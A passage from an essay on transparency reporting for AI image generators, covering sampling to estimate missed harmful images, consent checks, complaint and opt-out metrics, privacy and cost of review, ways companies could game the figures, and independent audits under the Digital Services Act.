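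The number of missed violations is the hardest figure to produce because such violations are rare. In the hypothetical case with 16,400 harmful images, a random sample of 100,000 would contain only one or two. If reviewers found none, the true monthly total could still be as high as about 30,000. The developer should sample more heavily where violations are likely and adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling. If all 16,400 came from 50 million edits of people's photographs, a random sample of 100,000 of those edits would contain about 33.

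Sampling still can't show whether the people shown agreed. A developer that relies on ticked boxes could choose 1,000 uploads at random and ask each user to send the person shown a link for confirming consent. Some people would ignore the link, so a missing answer wouldn't prove that the user lied, but a very low confirmation rate would suggest that a ticked box is weak evidence of consent.

Companies should report the median removal time, the share of all complaints they resolved within 48 hours, and the number still unresolved. To test its opt-outs, a developer could try to generate a likeness of each person on its list and report how many attempts succeeded. Even a report from OpenAI that it had received no opt-outs would show that it still keeps a list.

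A company could separate public figures from private people without identifying everyone. It could use one group for people its filters recognise by name or face, another for people who appear only in an uploaded photograph and a third for unclear cases. The division would be rough, since a county councillor would often be counted as a private person, but it could still show whether private people get worse protection than public figures.

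### Privacy, abuse, cost and gaming

The most serious objection to random sampling is privacy, because it means looking at users' private pictures. A reviewer trying to protect Daniel might see an intimate picture of him that he would hate anyone else to see. An automated grader could examine most of the sample, and people could check a small part of it under strict rules, with faces blurred where possible. The grader would make mistakes, so the report should include its error rate. Sampling would still intrude on users' privacy, but filters already inspect pictures before users see them, and the sample would be a tiny fraction of those pictures.

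Publishing the totals is less risky, though a single complaint from a country as small as Malta might identify the person who made it. Companies can reduce that risk by grouping the figures and delaying publication. Anthropic reports US national security requests only in a band, such as 0–99, and a year late. For complaints, a band that wide would hide too much, because readers couldn't tell zero from 99. Reporting small counts as "fewer than ten" would protect complainants well enough, and the company could still report zero as zero.

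A developer might also worry that detailed failure rates would show abusers which requests are most likely to get through. That is a good reason to withhold the prompts that worked and results for very narrow categories, and to wait a few months before publishing so that the developer can fix what it found. But it's a weak reason to publish nothing, since OpenAI already publishes failure rates for nine categories at release and evidently doesn't consider that too dangerous.

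The cost would be modest for a large developer. If a reviewer spends ten seconds on each picture, a sample of 100,000 takes about 278 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work for one person. Counting complaints should cost even less for companies such as Google that already collect them through a form. A new company with few staff would find the full report harder, so the reporting requirement should grow with the number of images a service makes. Headcount is a poor measure because a tiny company can produce an enormous number of nude pictures. Developers of open-weight models can't count images made on other people's computers, but they could report on their own hosted services, and sites that host the models could report downloads and removals.

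Companies could also game the figures. The easiest way to reduce missed violations is to refuse more requests, which is why the report has to include wrongful refusals. Definitions can also change how strict a company looks. In its EU report, OpenAI counts some warnings to users as suspensions of service. It explains this, but someone who saw only the total would overestimate how many people it had suspended.

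People outside the company can also distort the numbers. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, warns in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit legal tools such as copyright takedowns. A minister's supporters could similarly flood a complaint form to get cartoons of her removed. Separate counts of complaints received, upheld and found plainly unfounded would expose some of this abuse. The EU form already has a field for the number of users a platform suspended for sending plainly unfounded notices.

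Independent auditors could check what the public can't see. They should draw the samples themselves, because a company that chooses its own can leave out its worst product. Under the Digital Services Act, companies pay for their own audits, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient, but some results have been unfavorable. The accounting firm KPMG found that 43% of the audit reports for 2024/2025 gave a negative opinion on the duty to tell people promptly what a platform decided about their notice and how they can challenge it. Daniel would depend on that duty if he reported a picture of himself to a social network.
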